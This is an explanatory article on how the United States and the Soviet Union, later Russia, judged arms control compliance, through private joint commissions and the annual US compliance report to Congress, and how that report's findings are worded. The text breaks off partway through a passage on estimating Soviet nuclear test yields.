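# Unilateral national compliance reports alongside joint treaty commissions

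## How US–Soviet treaties left each party to judge compliance

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States signed eight nuclear arms control agreements, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. None of them created a court to rule on disputes or an inspectorate with authority over both governments. Each party monitored the other and decided for itself whether the other was complying. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) contrasts this with the many multilateral treaties that have their own organisations to collect data and settle disputes.

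Most of the US–Soviet treaties provided for a joint commission, where delegates from both parties discuss implementation and compliance in private and can act only when both parties agree. Since 1984, the US government has also published its own conclusions about whether the United States and other states keep their arms control agreements, in a recurring report to Congress called the compliance report.

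The lack of an inspectorate stems from an old disagreement. Krass, writing in 1985 for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, said that Americans regarded a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, while the Soviet government regarded inspection without disarmament as close to espionage. In the 1960s the two sides left underground explosions out of their first nuclear test ban partly because they could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. Satellites offered a way to avoid this dispute, since a government could watch from outside without asking permission.

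### Monitoring, verification and judgment

Checking on a treaty partner involves three activities, though people often call all of them "verification." Monitoring is the collection of data, such as images of a missile base or radio signals from a test flight. Verification, in the strict sense, compares the data with the treaty obligation. The compliance judgment is the legal and political decision about whether the other party has broken that obligation.

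Sources divide the work of monitoring and judging compliance differently, but under each scheme someone has to decide what the data mean. Edward Ifft, a veteran US arms control official, includes the political judgment in verification (*Witness for the Prosecution*, 2005). The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) has a separate stage of analysis, in which specialists sort and cross-check the raw data, before an evaluation that it calls essentially political. In an October 2005 statement that Iran Watch republished, US officials treated verification, compliance assessment and enforcement as distinct.

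A Defense Department paper attached to the White House memorandum Connor (1976), *SALT Compliance*, describes a case that illustrates the difference. The Interim Agreement of 1972 barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. In early 1973, US monitoring detected new Soviet silos. They would break the agreement if they were meant for missiles, but the Soviet government replied that they were launch-control posts. Washington could not confirm this at first, but further intelligence persuaded it that the explanation was probably true. President Ford nevertheless decided to raise the matter in early 1975, because the Soviet Union might later convert the silos to hold missiles, and there could be about 150 of them if the same building pattern spread to the whole missile force.

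Even extensive monitoring does not guarantee that verification is possible. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads while both were still collecting detailed data under an older treaty, START. But the Moscow Treaty had no agreed definition of the warheads it limited. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out, each side declared its own number and neither could check the other's. The limit also applied only on 31 December 2012, so before that day there was nothing to comply with or violate.

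### What each side could see

National technical means are a state's own systems for collecting information remotely, such as camera satellites, radars and equipment that intercepts electronic signals. They work from outside the other party's territory, and both governments would have run them for ordinary intelligence without any treaty. The treaties protected these systems. Under Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles, each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The article exempted current construction and overhaul practices, and it did not list the activities that would count as concealment.

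The parties tried to narrow such gaps in later agreements. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never brought into force, banned encrypting telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, wherever encryption would impede verification. It did not specify which data were needed for verification, so the testing state decided. In START (1991), the parties agreed not to encrypt this telemetry and to exchange tapes of it.

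Data exchange began with a simple table of weapon numbers in SALT II. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, required far more detailed data, as well as notice whenever a party moved or destroyed a missile. It was also the first of these treaties to allow extensive on-site inspection on US and Soviet territory, including permanent monitoring outside one missile assembly plant in each country. START added short-notice visits at which inspectors checked how many warheads a deployed missile carried. In the first eleven months of New START, which entered into force in 2011, the parties exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and US teams carried out 16 inspections and Russian teams 17.

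These inspectors worked for the opposing government, but even they did not judge compliance. A team could record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Ifft explains that this restriction made fieldwork less confrontational, and that a proper judgment might need information that an inspector at one site on one day could not have.

In the 1970s US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence that these methods would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The reasoning is that a violation too small to alter the military balance does little harm if it goes undetected, and a large one takes time to carry out. Officials in the Reagan administration found this standard too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union might break provisions of no military importance, and that letting it do so would harm the United States politically.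 Their standard of "effective verification" therefore also covered lesser violations that called for a political response. The Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice, at least when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

Many analysts of the 1970s and 1980s also objected that the United States would fail to respond even to a violation it had detected, because it would lack either the weapons or the political will. Better sensors could not answer this objection. The standard measures only the time available for a response, so it does not establish whether the United States would respond.

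### The mandate of the Standing Consultative Commission

If each party judges alone, it needs somewhere to put its suspicions to the other. The US delegation proposed a forum for this in the second week of the first strategic arms talks, in 1969. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty established it as the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), and the Interim Agreement used the same body. The article gave the parties seven tasks within the commission:

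- (a) to consider questions about compliance, and related situations "which may be considered ambiguous";
- (b) to provide, on a voluntary basis, the information that either party considers necessary to assure confidence in compliance;
- (c) to consider questions of unintended interference with national technical means;
- (d) to consider changes in the strategic situation that bear on the treaty;
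- (e) to agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling systems under the treaty;
- (f) to consider proposals for making the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- (g) to consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

Most of the clauses only require the parties to "consider" a matter. Only clause (e) commits them to agree on something, which is how to dismantle weapons. Clause (a) lets a party bring up conduct that it finds merely puzzling without first alleging a breach, which makes questions easier to raise, but it does not empower the commission to answer them. Clause (b) lets a suspected state choose what to show. Clause (c) covers only accidental interference; deliberate interference would already breach Article XII, and a party could raise it under clause (a).

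A memorandum of December 1972 and regulations of May 1973 set the commission's procedure. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it thought necessary. The commission would meet in Geneva at least twice a year, with the commissioners taking turns as chairman, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Either could also submit any matter within the commission's competence, even without advance notice, so neither side could keep an awkward subject off the agenda. The rules did not provide for a vote, a neutral chairman or referral to a third party, and a result needed both signatures. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the SCC could not impose sanctions on a party that violated the treaty.

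The commissioners acted on their governments' instructions. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) explains that the American side worked from instructions the president had approved. A Soviet commissioner who listened to a complaint in Geneva was hearing the US government's position, and could reply only with his own government's position.

Regulation 8 made the proceedings private and allowed publication only with the express consent of both commissioners. The US officials of 1976 believed that privacy had produced franker exchanges about strategic weapons. They were describing their own institution, so their view calls for some caution, but it is plausible because a government can more easily explain a secret programme, or quietly stop one, when the public is not watching. The rule also kept the commission's successes private, including its 1974 procedures for dismantling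 anti-missile systems. These became public only after the United States proposed in August 1991 to declassify them along with four other agreements, and Russia later consented.

The rule restricted publication of the commission's proceedings but did not cover what a government could tell its own legislature from its own intelligence, and the line between the two was unclear from early on. In January 1976 the Defense Department prepared an unclassified account for Congress of the compliance issues both sides had raised, which referred to discussions in the SCC. In the papers Connor forwarded, the official who circulated the draft suggested that it might be appropriate to notify the Soviet government when the letters went out.

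### The later commissions

The INF Treaty had its own joint commission, the Special Verification Commission (SVC). START had the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). The BCC met twice in New START's first eleven months. All three commissions kept the basic design of two delegations and no arbiter.

START did set deadlines. Under the START commission's protocol, a party with an urgent compliance concern could demand a special session. The other party had seven days to reply and could postpone the meeting by at most ten days. The session could last no more than 30 days. The complaining party could propose a visit to the suspect site, but the other could offer a different remedy instead, so access still depended on consent. The protocol also lifted some of the SCC's secrecy. Discussions stayed confidential, but documents recording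 agreements were not confidential unless the commission decided otherwise. According to Ifft, the commission had issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements by 2005.

### Treaties with a standing organisation

Some other treaties delegate more of this work to international bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian nuclear programmes for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does comparable work for the chemical weapons ban. Such bodies have inspectors who work for no single party, and a board or council through which many governments reach a collective judgment. This matters a good deal to a state without satellites. Ifft asks how Bolivia, for example, could reach an informed view of technical activities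 in Iran by itself.

However, the difference is smaller than it looks. These organisations cannot bind their members as the UN Security Council can, and each member keeps the right to judge for itself, as the United States has insisted. In 2003 the IAEA's board reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but neither had acted when Ifft wrote two years later. A member may also withhold evidence from an organisation to protect its intelligence sources and methods. Ifft concludes that an international body can know enough to declare a state in non-compliance but should be wary of certifying that a state complies. Enforcement was weak under both arrangements, but the bilateral treaties also lacked a finding from someone other than the accuser.

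### A private channel and a public one

A US official who suspected a Soviet violation had two outlets. One was the joint commission, along with ordinary diplomacy, which was private and equally open to both parties. By January 1976 the Soviet Union had raised four complaints about American conduct in the commission or through diplomats, including one about the shelters that US crews placed over missile silos during construction work. The participants could discuss classified details and accept a change in behaviour without an admission of guilt.

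The US government alone writes the compliance report, including the chapter on American compliance. A statute requires the president to submit the report every year, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023). The State Department prepares it from facts that the intelligence agencies supply, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur (U.S. Department of State, 2024). The U.S. Department of State's 2005 edition described the intended readers as policymakers, Congress and, through an unclassified version, the public. The accused state takes no part in the drafting and cannot veto the wording.

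A joint commission depends on its treaty for its legal basis, while the duty to publish a compliance report rests on American law, which Russia has no power to end. New START, the last of the eight agreements still in force, expired on 5 February 2026, and its joint commission, the BCC, lost its legal basis the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that the treaty's expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

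## How Congress created the annual compliance report

In legislation for fiscal year 1984, Congress instructed President Reagan to submit a single report on whether the Soviet Union was complying with its arms control agreements. Congress did not ask for any account of American conduct. By 1994 it had made the report annual and extended it to cover the United States and all the other parties to U.S. arms control agreements.

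### Pressure from the Senate

The Reagan administration already had a group assessing Soviet compliance when Congress made this request. In a message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), Reagan wrote that growing concern about Soviet conduct had led him to set up a senior group on verification and compliance in 1982. The accompanying fact sheet describes an interagency Arms Control Verification Committee, created about a year before January 1984 under the president's national security adviser. The two are probably the same body.

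According to the fact sheet, many members of Congress had also expressed serious concerns. In *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, James McClure (1984), a Republican senator from Idaho and a critic of Soviet conduct, compared the situation with the 1930s. Speaking nine days after Reagan delivered the first report, he quoted Winston Churchill, who told the House of Commons in November 1934 that the British government knew about German rearmament but had shrunk from saying so. Churchill thought this was because a minister who accused a great power of breaking a treaty would immediately have to back up the charge. He accepted that the House should leave the main responsibility for the country's safety to the government, but not that it could give up its own.

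This is a reasonable argument for requiring a report by law. A government that suspects a violation may prefer to keep quiet, since an accusation leads to demands for proof and for a response. A reporting statute makes it harder to keep quiet but does not ensure that the accusations are accurate, and McClure's own list shows how far they could go beyond the official view.

McClure's list had 31 numbered items under SALT II, the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement alone. It also covered nuclear tests, chemical and biological weapons, Soviet forces in Cuba, and 120 cases of forgery, propaganda and similar operations. It included the launch-control silos of the 1970s because their design was too similar to a missile silo's, although US officials had largely accepted the Soviet explanation. McClure also alleged that the Soviet Union had covertly deployed 100 to 200 SS-16s, a mobile long-range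 missile that SALT II banned. The administration described the evidence as somewhat ambiguous and found only a "probable" violation.

### The reports of 1984 and 1985

Reagan sent the first report on 23 January 1984. Congress received a classified text, and the public received his message and a fact sheet. The report covered seven matters, from toxin weapons to a new radar in Siberia, and the administration found a Soviet violation or probable violation in each. Some of the commitments at issue were not treaties in force. The United States had not ratified SALT II, for example, and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, under which states give notice of large military exercises, was a political commitment. Reagan's only statement about American compliance was that the United States was continuing to carry out its obligations.

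Congress had asked for one report, but the administration evidently expected to return to the subject. Reagan called the seven matters "initial issues," and the fact sheet mentioned others under study.

The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel affiliated with the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), had sent Reagan another study in December 1983. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the panel accused the Soviet Union of "material breaches" of half of the 26 arms agreements it had joined. This was a much stronger charge than the administration had made, because a material breach is a violation serious enough to allow the other party to suspend or end a treaty.

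The White House held the study for ten months. Reagan said he had not had time to study it, but Time magazine pointed out that he had also adopted a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow during his re-election campaign. In October 1984, under pressure from conservative Republican senators, the White House released a summary, and Reagan sent the study to Congress without formally endorsing it. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and lobbying group, dismissed the findings as largely stale. The panel had also accused the Soviet Union of violating a 1936 convention, which the United States had never signed, by sending aircraft carriers through the Turkish straits.

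Churchill's point about reluctant governments seems to apply here, since the White House had a political reason to keep a harsh accusation quiet. But the senators' pressure produced a document that the president would not adopt as his own. In a message of 1 February 1985, Reagan described it as an advisory study that the committee had prepared independently (Reagan Library, 1985).

That message accompanied the administration's next report. Congress had requested the report in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1985 and its conference report, this time in both classified and unclassified versions. The administration updated its seven original findings and added new issues. It also cleared the Soviet Union on two points under the Interim Agreement, the reuse of dismantled missile sites and the conversion of old missile submarines. The public version was incomplete, and Reagan told Congress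 that the administration was reviewing other compliance issues that it would not yet disclose.

A third administration report followed on 23 December 1985. In it Reagan wrote of a "pattern" of Soviet noncompliance across several agreements.

### Two statutes and their replacement

By then the reports no longer depended on requests in successive annual bills. Notes in *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal law, list two reporting statutes from 1985. The first, of 16 August, added a section to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act on reports about adherence to and compliance with arms control agreements. The second, of 8 November, required the president to report every year on Soviet compliance.

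The two duties overlapped, at least in subject. Reagan's 1987 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* cited both the November statute, Public Law 99-145, and a Senate resolution of 17 February 1987 that called Soviet violations an important obstacle to acceptable new agreements. The resolution passed by 93 votes to 2, so concern about Soviet compliance had spread well beyond the conservative Republicans who had pressed for the advisory committee's study.

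Congress repealed the November statute on 17 December 1993, two years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The August statute stayed in force, with amendments, until 30 April 1994, when Congress repealed it and, in the same act, created the present reporting duty, now section 2593a of Title 22. The 1994 act covered American compliance as well as that of other countries, and required the president to discuss foreign governments' breaches of their nuclear nonproliferation commitments to the United States.

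### Who has written the report

Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, wrote in the State Department paper *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) that ACDA prepared the early reports and that the State Department took over when the government abolished ACDA in 1999. This is a fair summary of the 1990s, but it simplifies how the reports began. Congress addressed its 1984 request to the president, and the official papers presented the findings as those of the US government as a whole. ACDA staff may well have done much of the drafting, but the 1984 mandate did not make ACDA the author. The advisory committee's connection with ACDA may have added to the confusion about authorship.

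The 1994 act required the president to submit a report prepared by the director of ACDA, who had to consult the secretary of state, other senior officials and the Director of Central Intelligence, then the head of the intelligence agencies. An act of October 1998 moved the drafting to the secretary of state, effective 1 April 1999.

The 1998 act also gave the intelligence agencies a stronger role. Under the 1994 wording, ACDA only had to consult the Director of Central Intelligence. Since 1999 the secretary of state has needed the director's concurrence, while the secretaries of defence and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still only have to be consulted. The statute still names the Director of Central Intelligence, but a later law transferred this role to the Director of National Intelligence. Congress thus gave the drafting to the department that conducts diplomacy with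 the accused states and let the intelligence chief block a text that misused the evidence. The statute does not specify what happens if the secretary and the director disagree.

### What the statute requires

The president must send the report by 15 April to the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees of both houses. The deadline was originally 31 January, until Congress moved it in 2002. PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, a third-party summary updated in April 2026, gives the same April date. The report must contain:

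- US objectives in arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament for the coming year;
- the state of current negotiations and their prospects;
- a detailed assessment of whether the United States is keeping its own agreements;
- a detailed assessment of whether other countries are keeping the agreements and commitments in which the United States takes part;
- a discussion of serious breaches of nuclear nonproliferation commitments to the United States;
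- every open question about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

In the self-assessment, the administration must describe how each agency ensures compliance and which military programmes are relevant to it. It must also include any substantive questions raised during the year and any corrective action. In principle, this would show Congress what other governments had complained about.

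The public text of the 2025 edition falls short of this. In four pages on American compliance, the U.S. Department of State concluded that the United States had met all its obligations in 2024. It added that whenever another country formally raised a legitimate concern, US officials reviewed it and confirmed American compliance. The classified annexes may identify those concerns, but a reader of the public text cannot tell what they were or who decided whether a concern was legitimate.

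The administration must do more when reporting on other countries. Wherever a compliance question exists, it must describe the issue and its efforts to resolve it with the other party, assess any damage to US interests, and recommend ways to redress that damage. If the president reports in two consecutive years that a country is not fully complying with its binding nonproliferation commitments, the second report must assess what the United States needs to do to compensate.

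The statute comes closest to the joint commissions in requiring a description of efforts at resolution. This implies that US officials will talk to the accused state, but the statute does not require them to use a commission or wait for the state's answer before publishing.

### Questions that stay open

A 1999 amendment made it harder for the administration to drop an accusation that had become diplomatically awkward. Once a significant question has appeared in a report issued in 1995 or later, every subsequent report must discuss it until the parties have resolved it and the administration has explained the resolution to Congress in detail.

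The 2025 entry on Burma shows that the rule can keep a state in the report for more than a decade without any new evidence against it. The State Department wrote that the evidence did not support a conclusion that Burma had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, and it had no new concerns or analysis. The entry remained because Washington was still dissatisfied with Burma's lack of openness about past nuclear work. For details, the department referred readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions.

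Absence from the public text is harder to interpret, because the report must be unclassified but may have classified annexes. Since 1999 the administration has had to summarise in detail, at least in those annexes, what the intelligence agencies know and conclude about possible noncompliance. The 2025 edition refers to "secret" and "top secret" annexes, some of which may contain findings that the public text omits. Ford gives an example from nuclear testing in which an omission did not indicate compliance. The 2017 and 2018 editions mentioned countries' voluntary moratoria on tests without indicating whether anyone was observing them, and noted only that more information was available at a higher classification. In 2019 the State Department published its assessment that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield.

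### The penalty for lateness

The administration has often missed its deadline. The edition described in DefenceTalk's *State Department Issues Report Card on Weapons Agreements*, apparently that of 2005, came out on 30 August. The U.S. Department of State released the 2010 edition in July. The 2012 edition came out in August and the 2014 edition in July. In *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Spring and Dodge (2012) called the 2012 edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand a more thorough analysis.

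A December 2013 law required the president to brief the committees on the latest report by 15 May each year. In November 2015 Congress replaced this requirement with a stronger one. If the president does not submit the report by 15 April, the Director of National Intelligence must send the committees an unclassified assessment of other countries' compliance by 15 June.

Unlike the usual report, this substitute would not come from the State Department or cover American compliance. The statute does not require the director to consult any other department. A president who misses the deadline therefore risks letting the intelligence agencies give Congress their own account of foreign violations, without the diplomats' wording, which is a fairly strong incentive to be on time.

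The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions are all dated April, so the rule may have worked. But the administration can also meet the deadline without completing the report. On 15 April 2020, the State Department gave Congress and the public only an executive summary, while the full text awaited a declassification review.

For one treaty, the INF Treaty, Congress wanted more than an annual report. After the State Department announced in July 2014 that Russia was violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, Congress passed a law in December 2014 requiring a separate report within 90 days and briefings every six months. In 2017 Congress also required the Director of National Intelligence to notify it within 15 days of determining that Russia had developed, tested or deployed a system inconsistent with the treaty.

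### From one country to many

The early reports covered only the Soviet Union, and their scope could grow or shrink. In 1987 Reagan left SALT II and the Interim Agreement out of the main findings because he had ended American observance of both the year before.

Ford links the later expansion to the 1994 statute, after which the reports began to assess other countries under agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the change had begun earlier, since the January 1993 report, which he quotes, already warned that "a number of nations" were disregarding their commitments on biological and nuclear weapons. The end of the Cold War had changed Washington's concerns, and Congress then wrote the wider scope into law.

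The report grew further through amendments and new agreements. In 1999 Congress extended it to political commitments, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among governments to restrain missile exports. The first assessment of such commitments appeared in 2003. The 2005 edition was the first to cover the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The edition that DefenceTalk described also praised Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes and Albania's agreement to destroy old chemical weapons.

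The countries covered under a given treaty have changed between editions, even when the treaty has not. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that the biological weapons chapter covered only Russia in 2018, while the 2019 edition added profiles of other countries. The U.S. Department of State's 2023 report had entries for Azerbaijan and Belarus under the Vienna Document, a set of European rules on military transparency, but those entries do not appear in the 2025 table of contents.

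The 2025 edition has separate entries for nine countries: Armenia, Burma, China, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Uzbekistan. The State Department covered Russia's conduct under New START, then the most important bilateral nuclear treaty, in an appended report rather than in the main chapters. The Senate had required that report when it approved the treaty.

### Missing years and the 2026 edition

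The law has called for regular reports since 1985, but the series has gaps. None appeared in 1986. Reagan's 1987 message lists his earlier reports, which run from January 1984 to December 1985, and includes none from 1986. The longest gap that the record supports is from 2006 to 2009. Ford's survey draws on editions from 1984 to 2020 but cites none from those four years. The 2010 edition also assessed Russian restrictions on Open Skies flights from 2004 through 2008, as one would expect after a long gap.

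The record for other years is less certain. Ford mentions no edition from 1989, 1992, 1995 to 2002, or 2004. But he was writing about Russian conduct rather than cataloguing the reports, and he also omits the 1987 report, which certainly exists. The 1999 amendment refers to reports issued during 1995, which suggests at least one appeared that year. Ford cites an edition for every year from 2010 to 2020.

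The latest known edition, from April 2025, covers 2024. The State Department said in the introduction that these events took place under the previous administration and that future assessments would consider the new administration's approach to arms control. The next edition was due on 15 April 2026. If the president missed that date, the Director of National Intelligence had to send Congress a report by 15 June. It is unclear whether Congress received either report, so any change of approach remains undocumented.

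DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Senate in March that a reorganisation in the summer of 2025 had increased the bureaus under him from three to five. One of the original three, the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, had led work on the 2025 edition of the report. The reorganisation did not affect the duty to report, because the statute names the secretary of state and not a bureau.

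The government can also make an accusation without waiting for the annual report. In a February 2026 speech in Geneva, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary for arms control and nonproliferation, released declassified details of a nuclear test that the United States believes China conducted in June 2020. China's ambassador called the allegation completely unfounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

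## How intelligence becomes a finding

Before the US government publishes a finding, officials must determine what an agreement requires and what another state has done. In the 2025 edition, the U.S. Department of State said it considers the exact language of the obligation, interpreted under international law. It compares this with information from intelligence, inspections and other cooperative measures, public sources and diplomatic exchanges, including anything the accused state has provided. The law or the facts may still be unclear after this review, so how officials word their doubts matters a good deal.

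### One missile, from treaty text to finding

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began testing an intercontinental missile that US officials called the SS-X-25. SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet government had named the SS-X-24 as its choice, so the legal question was whether the SS-X-25 was also new. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly the weight of the payload it can carry), or if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant. According to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, the Soviet government called the SS-X-25 a modernised version of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s.

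US analysts had to check this claim remotely, by monitoring flight tests. Telemetry would have helped them most, but the Soviet Union encrypted much of it. When the administration reported to Congress in January 1984, only one test had provided data on the weight of the reentry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere.

That one test gave the administration a fallback argument. SALT II required the reentry vehicle on existing types of single-warhead missile to weigh at least half the throw-weight, so that neither side could quickly convert such missiles to carry several warheads. The SS-X-25's vehicle appeared to be too light, though the evidence for this came from a single test. The administration could therefore argue that the missile was either a second new type, when the treaty allowed only one, or an existing type that broke the weight rule.

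The administration also had to decide what kind of obligation SALT II imposed, because the United States had never ratified it. It held that until 1981, when Washington made clear it would not ratify, both governments had a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". After that, each side had only a political commitment to respect the limits as long as the other did. The finding on the SS-X-25 therefore concerned a political commitment.

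A compliance finding was a presidential decision based on intelligence, not an intelligence estimate. The interagency Arms Control Verification Committee assessed the evidence and worked with a senior policy group on recommendations for the president. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a directive that Reagan issued on 6 February, contains his judgments on 19 issues. In it he changed the finding on the SS-X-25 from a "probable violation" to a violation, citing convincing evidence from two years of testing. The procedure was similar two years later. In the covering memorandum to the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, wrote that the directive reflected the president's judgments and that both the secret and the public reports would incorporate them.

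The analysts did not all agree. Time reported that the intelligence agencies considered the SS-X-25 definitely a second new type. But some analysts thought SALT II's imprecise definition left a loophole for a second missile if it was similar enough to an existing one. Their doubt was more about what the treaty meant than how the missile performed. In the 1985 directive, Reagan addressed the Soviet argument but did not mention any disagreement among Americans.

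### The seven findings of January 1984

For each finding in the first report, the table gives the obligation, its legal status and the wording of the finding, taken from the fact sheet the Reagan Library published.

| Matter | Obligation | Legal status | Wording of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and toxin weapons | Biological Weapons Convention: no development, production, stockpiling or transfer. Geneva Protocol: no first use in war | Legal obligation; both treaties in force | "have repeatedly violated" |
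| Zapad-81 military exercise | Helsinki Final Act: advance notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 ground troops | Political commitment | "violated" |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | ABM Treaty: early-warning radars only on the national periphery and facing outward | Legal obligation; treaty in force | "almost certainly constitutes a violation" |
| Encryption of missile telemetry | SALT II: no encryption that impedes verification | Legal obligation before 1981, political commitment afterwards | "constitute a violation" |
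| SS-X-25 missile | SALT II: one new type of light intercontinental missile; minimum reentry-vehicle weight for existing single-warhead types | Political commitment | "probable violation" of the new-type limit, on "somewhat ambiguous" evidence; otherwise "would be a violation" of the weight rule |
| SS-16 missile | SALT II: no production, testing or deployment | Legal obligation before 1981, political commitment afterwards | "probable violation," with no "definitive conclusion" |
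| Underground nuclear tests | Threshold Test Ban Treaty: no test above 150 kilotons | Signed but unratified; legal duty not to defeat its object and purpose | "likely violation," with no "definitive conclusion" |

The fact sheet does not define "almost certainly," "probable" or "likely," or give percentages for them, so a reader cannot tell whether the administration was more confident about the SS-16 than about the nuclear tests or only chose a different word.

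The same hedges covered different kinds of doubt. At Krasnoyarsk, satellites showed the radar's location and orientation, but the ABM Treaty exempted radars for tracking objects in space, so the radar's purpose remained open to argument. The doubt about the SS-16 was factual, because the United States was unsure whether the Soviet Union had deployed the missiles at Plesetsk, a test range in northern Russia. The nuclear tests involved both uncertain measurements and a somewhat flexible rule. Because nobody could predict a weapon's yield precisely, the parties had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

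Reagan's covering message was firmer than the fact sheet about one violation. He wrote that the Soviet Union was violating a SALT II rule on missile modernisation, apparently the rule on reentry-vehicle weight. In the fact sheet this was only the fallback argument, based on one test, but a member of Congress who read only the message would not have known that.

A finding could also persist without fresh evidence. In February 1985 Reagan acknowledged that there were no confirmed chemical or toxin attacks in Laos, Kampuchea or Afghanistan during 1984. By 1987 further studies of reported attacks had produced no positive results. Both times he concluded that there was no basis for amending the earlier finding of Soviet involvement.

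### From degrees of certainty to categories

The February 1985 directive covered more issues and used a wider range of terms. It called Soviet work on movable anti-missile components a "potential violation" and the rapid reloading of anti-missile launchers an "ambiguous situation." It described the evidence on upgraded air-defence missiles as "insufficient to assess compliance."

One of Reagan's judgments was difficult to interpret. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment in an anti-missile role, and the United States had often seen the Soviet Union operate air-defence and anti-missile equipment at the same time. Reagan judged that the evidence was insufficient to assess compliance fully, but also that the Soviet Union had probably violated the ban and that in several cases a violation might be "highly probable." The Verification Committee had not finished its work on the issue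 when he issued the directive.

Several of the 1985 judgments concerned what the Soviet Union might do later, particularly that it "may be preparing" a missile defence of its whole territory. The U.S. Department of State no longer makes findings that relate only to possible future violations, although it says that it monitors such situations closely. The 2025 edition has three main terms:

- A **violation** is an act or omission that the United States has determined is contrary to a state's obligations under a legally binding agreement. The department may also call it "non-compliance."
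- A **compliance concern** exists when the United States has reason to believe that a state may not have complied, but legal or factual uncertainty has prevented a determination.
- **Adherence** replaces "compliance" for political commitments, so the equivalent terms are "non-adherence" and "adherence concern."

In 1984 Reagan could write that his government had "determined" that a violation was probable. Under the 2025 definitions this is a contradiction, because a determination means the government has resolved its doubts enough to call the conduct a violation. The 1984 findings on the SS-16 and on nuclear testing would now presumably be concerns. Those on the Zapad-81 exercise and on encryption in the years after 1981 would be findings of non-adherence. The Krasnoyarsk finding is harder to classify because the administration was almost certain of a violation, and by February 1985 it had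 dropped the qualifier.

The newer terms show more clearly whether the government has made up its mind, but not how strong a suspicion is. The 2025 edition expresses concerns about both China and Iran under the Biological Weapons Convention, based partly on a lack of evidence of compliance in China's case and on an assessment of intentions in Iran's. The State Department says that China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, and has no information showing that China destroyed it as the convention requires. The department has difficulty distinguishing Iran's permitted medical and defensive work from prohibited work, but believes that the Iranian government still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes.

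The report's layout can also cause confusion, because each country entry has a section headed "Conduct Giving Rise to Compliance Concerns," even where the department has already found a violation, as it has for North Korea.

Critics have complained that hedged wording makes the report less useful. Spring and Dodge objected that the 2012 edition contained very few conclusive assessments. They pointed out that the State Department called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations on biological weapons, yet had not raised the matter with the Russian government. They blamed the Obama administration's policy preferences, but also suggested that the United States might lack the satellites, sensors and other intelligence resources needed to draw firm conclusions. Congress could reasonably demand plainer wording if officials were softening what they knew, but if officials did not know, plainer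 wording would only have hidden their uncertainty.

### Estimating the yield of a Soviet test

The finding on nuclear tests is unusual because it depended on a calculation that scientists outside the government could check. From 31 March 1976 the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, where one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Seismic stations recorded the waves from each Soviet explosion. Seismologists converted the size of the P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior, into a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. For large explosions, magnitude and yield are related by:

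magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

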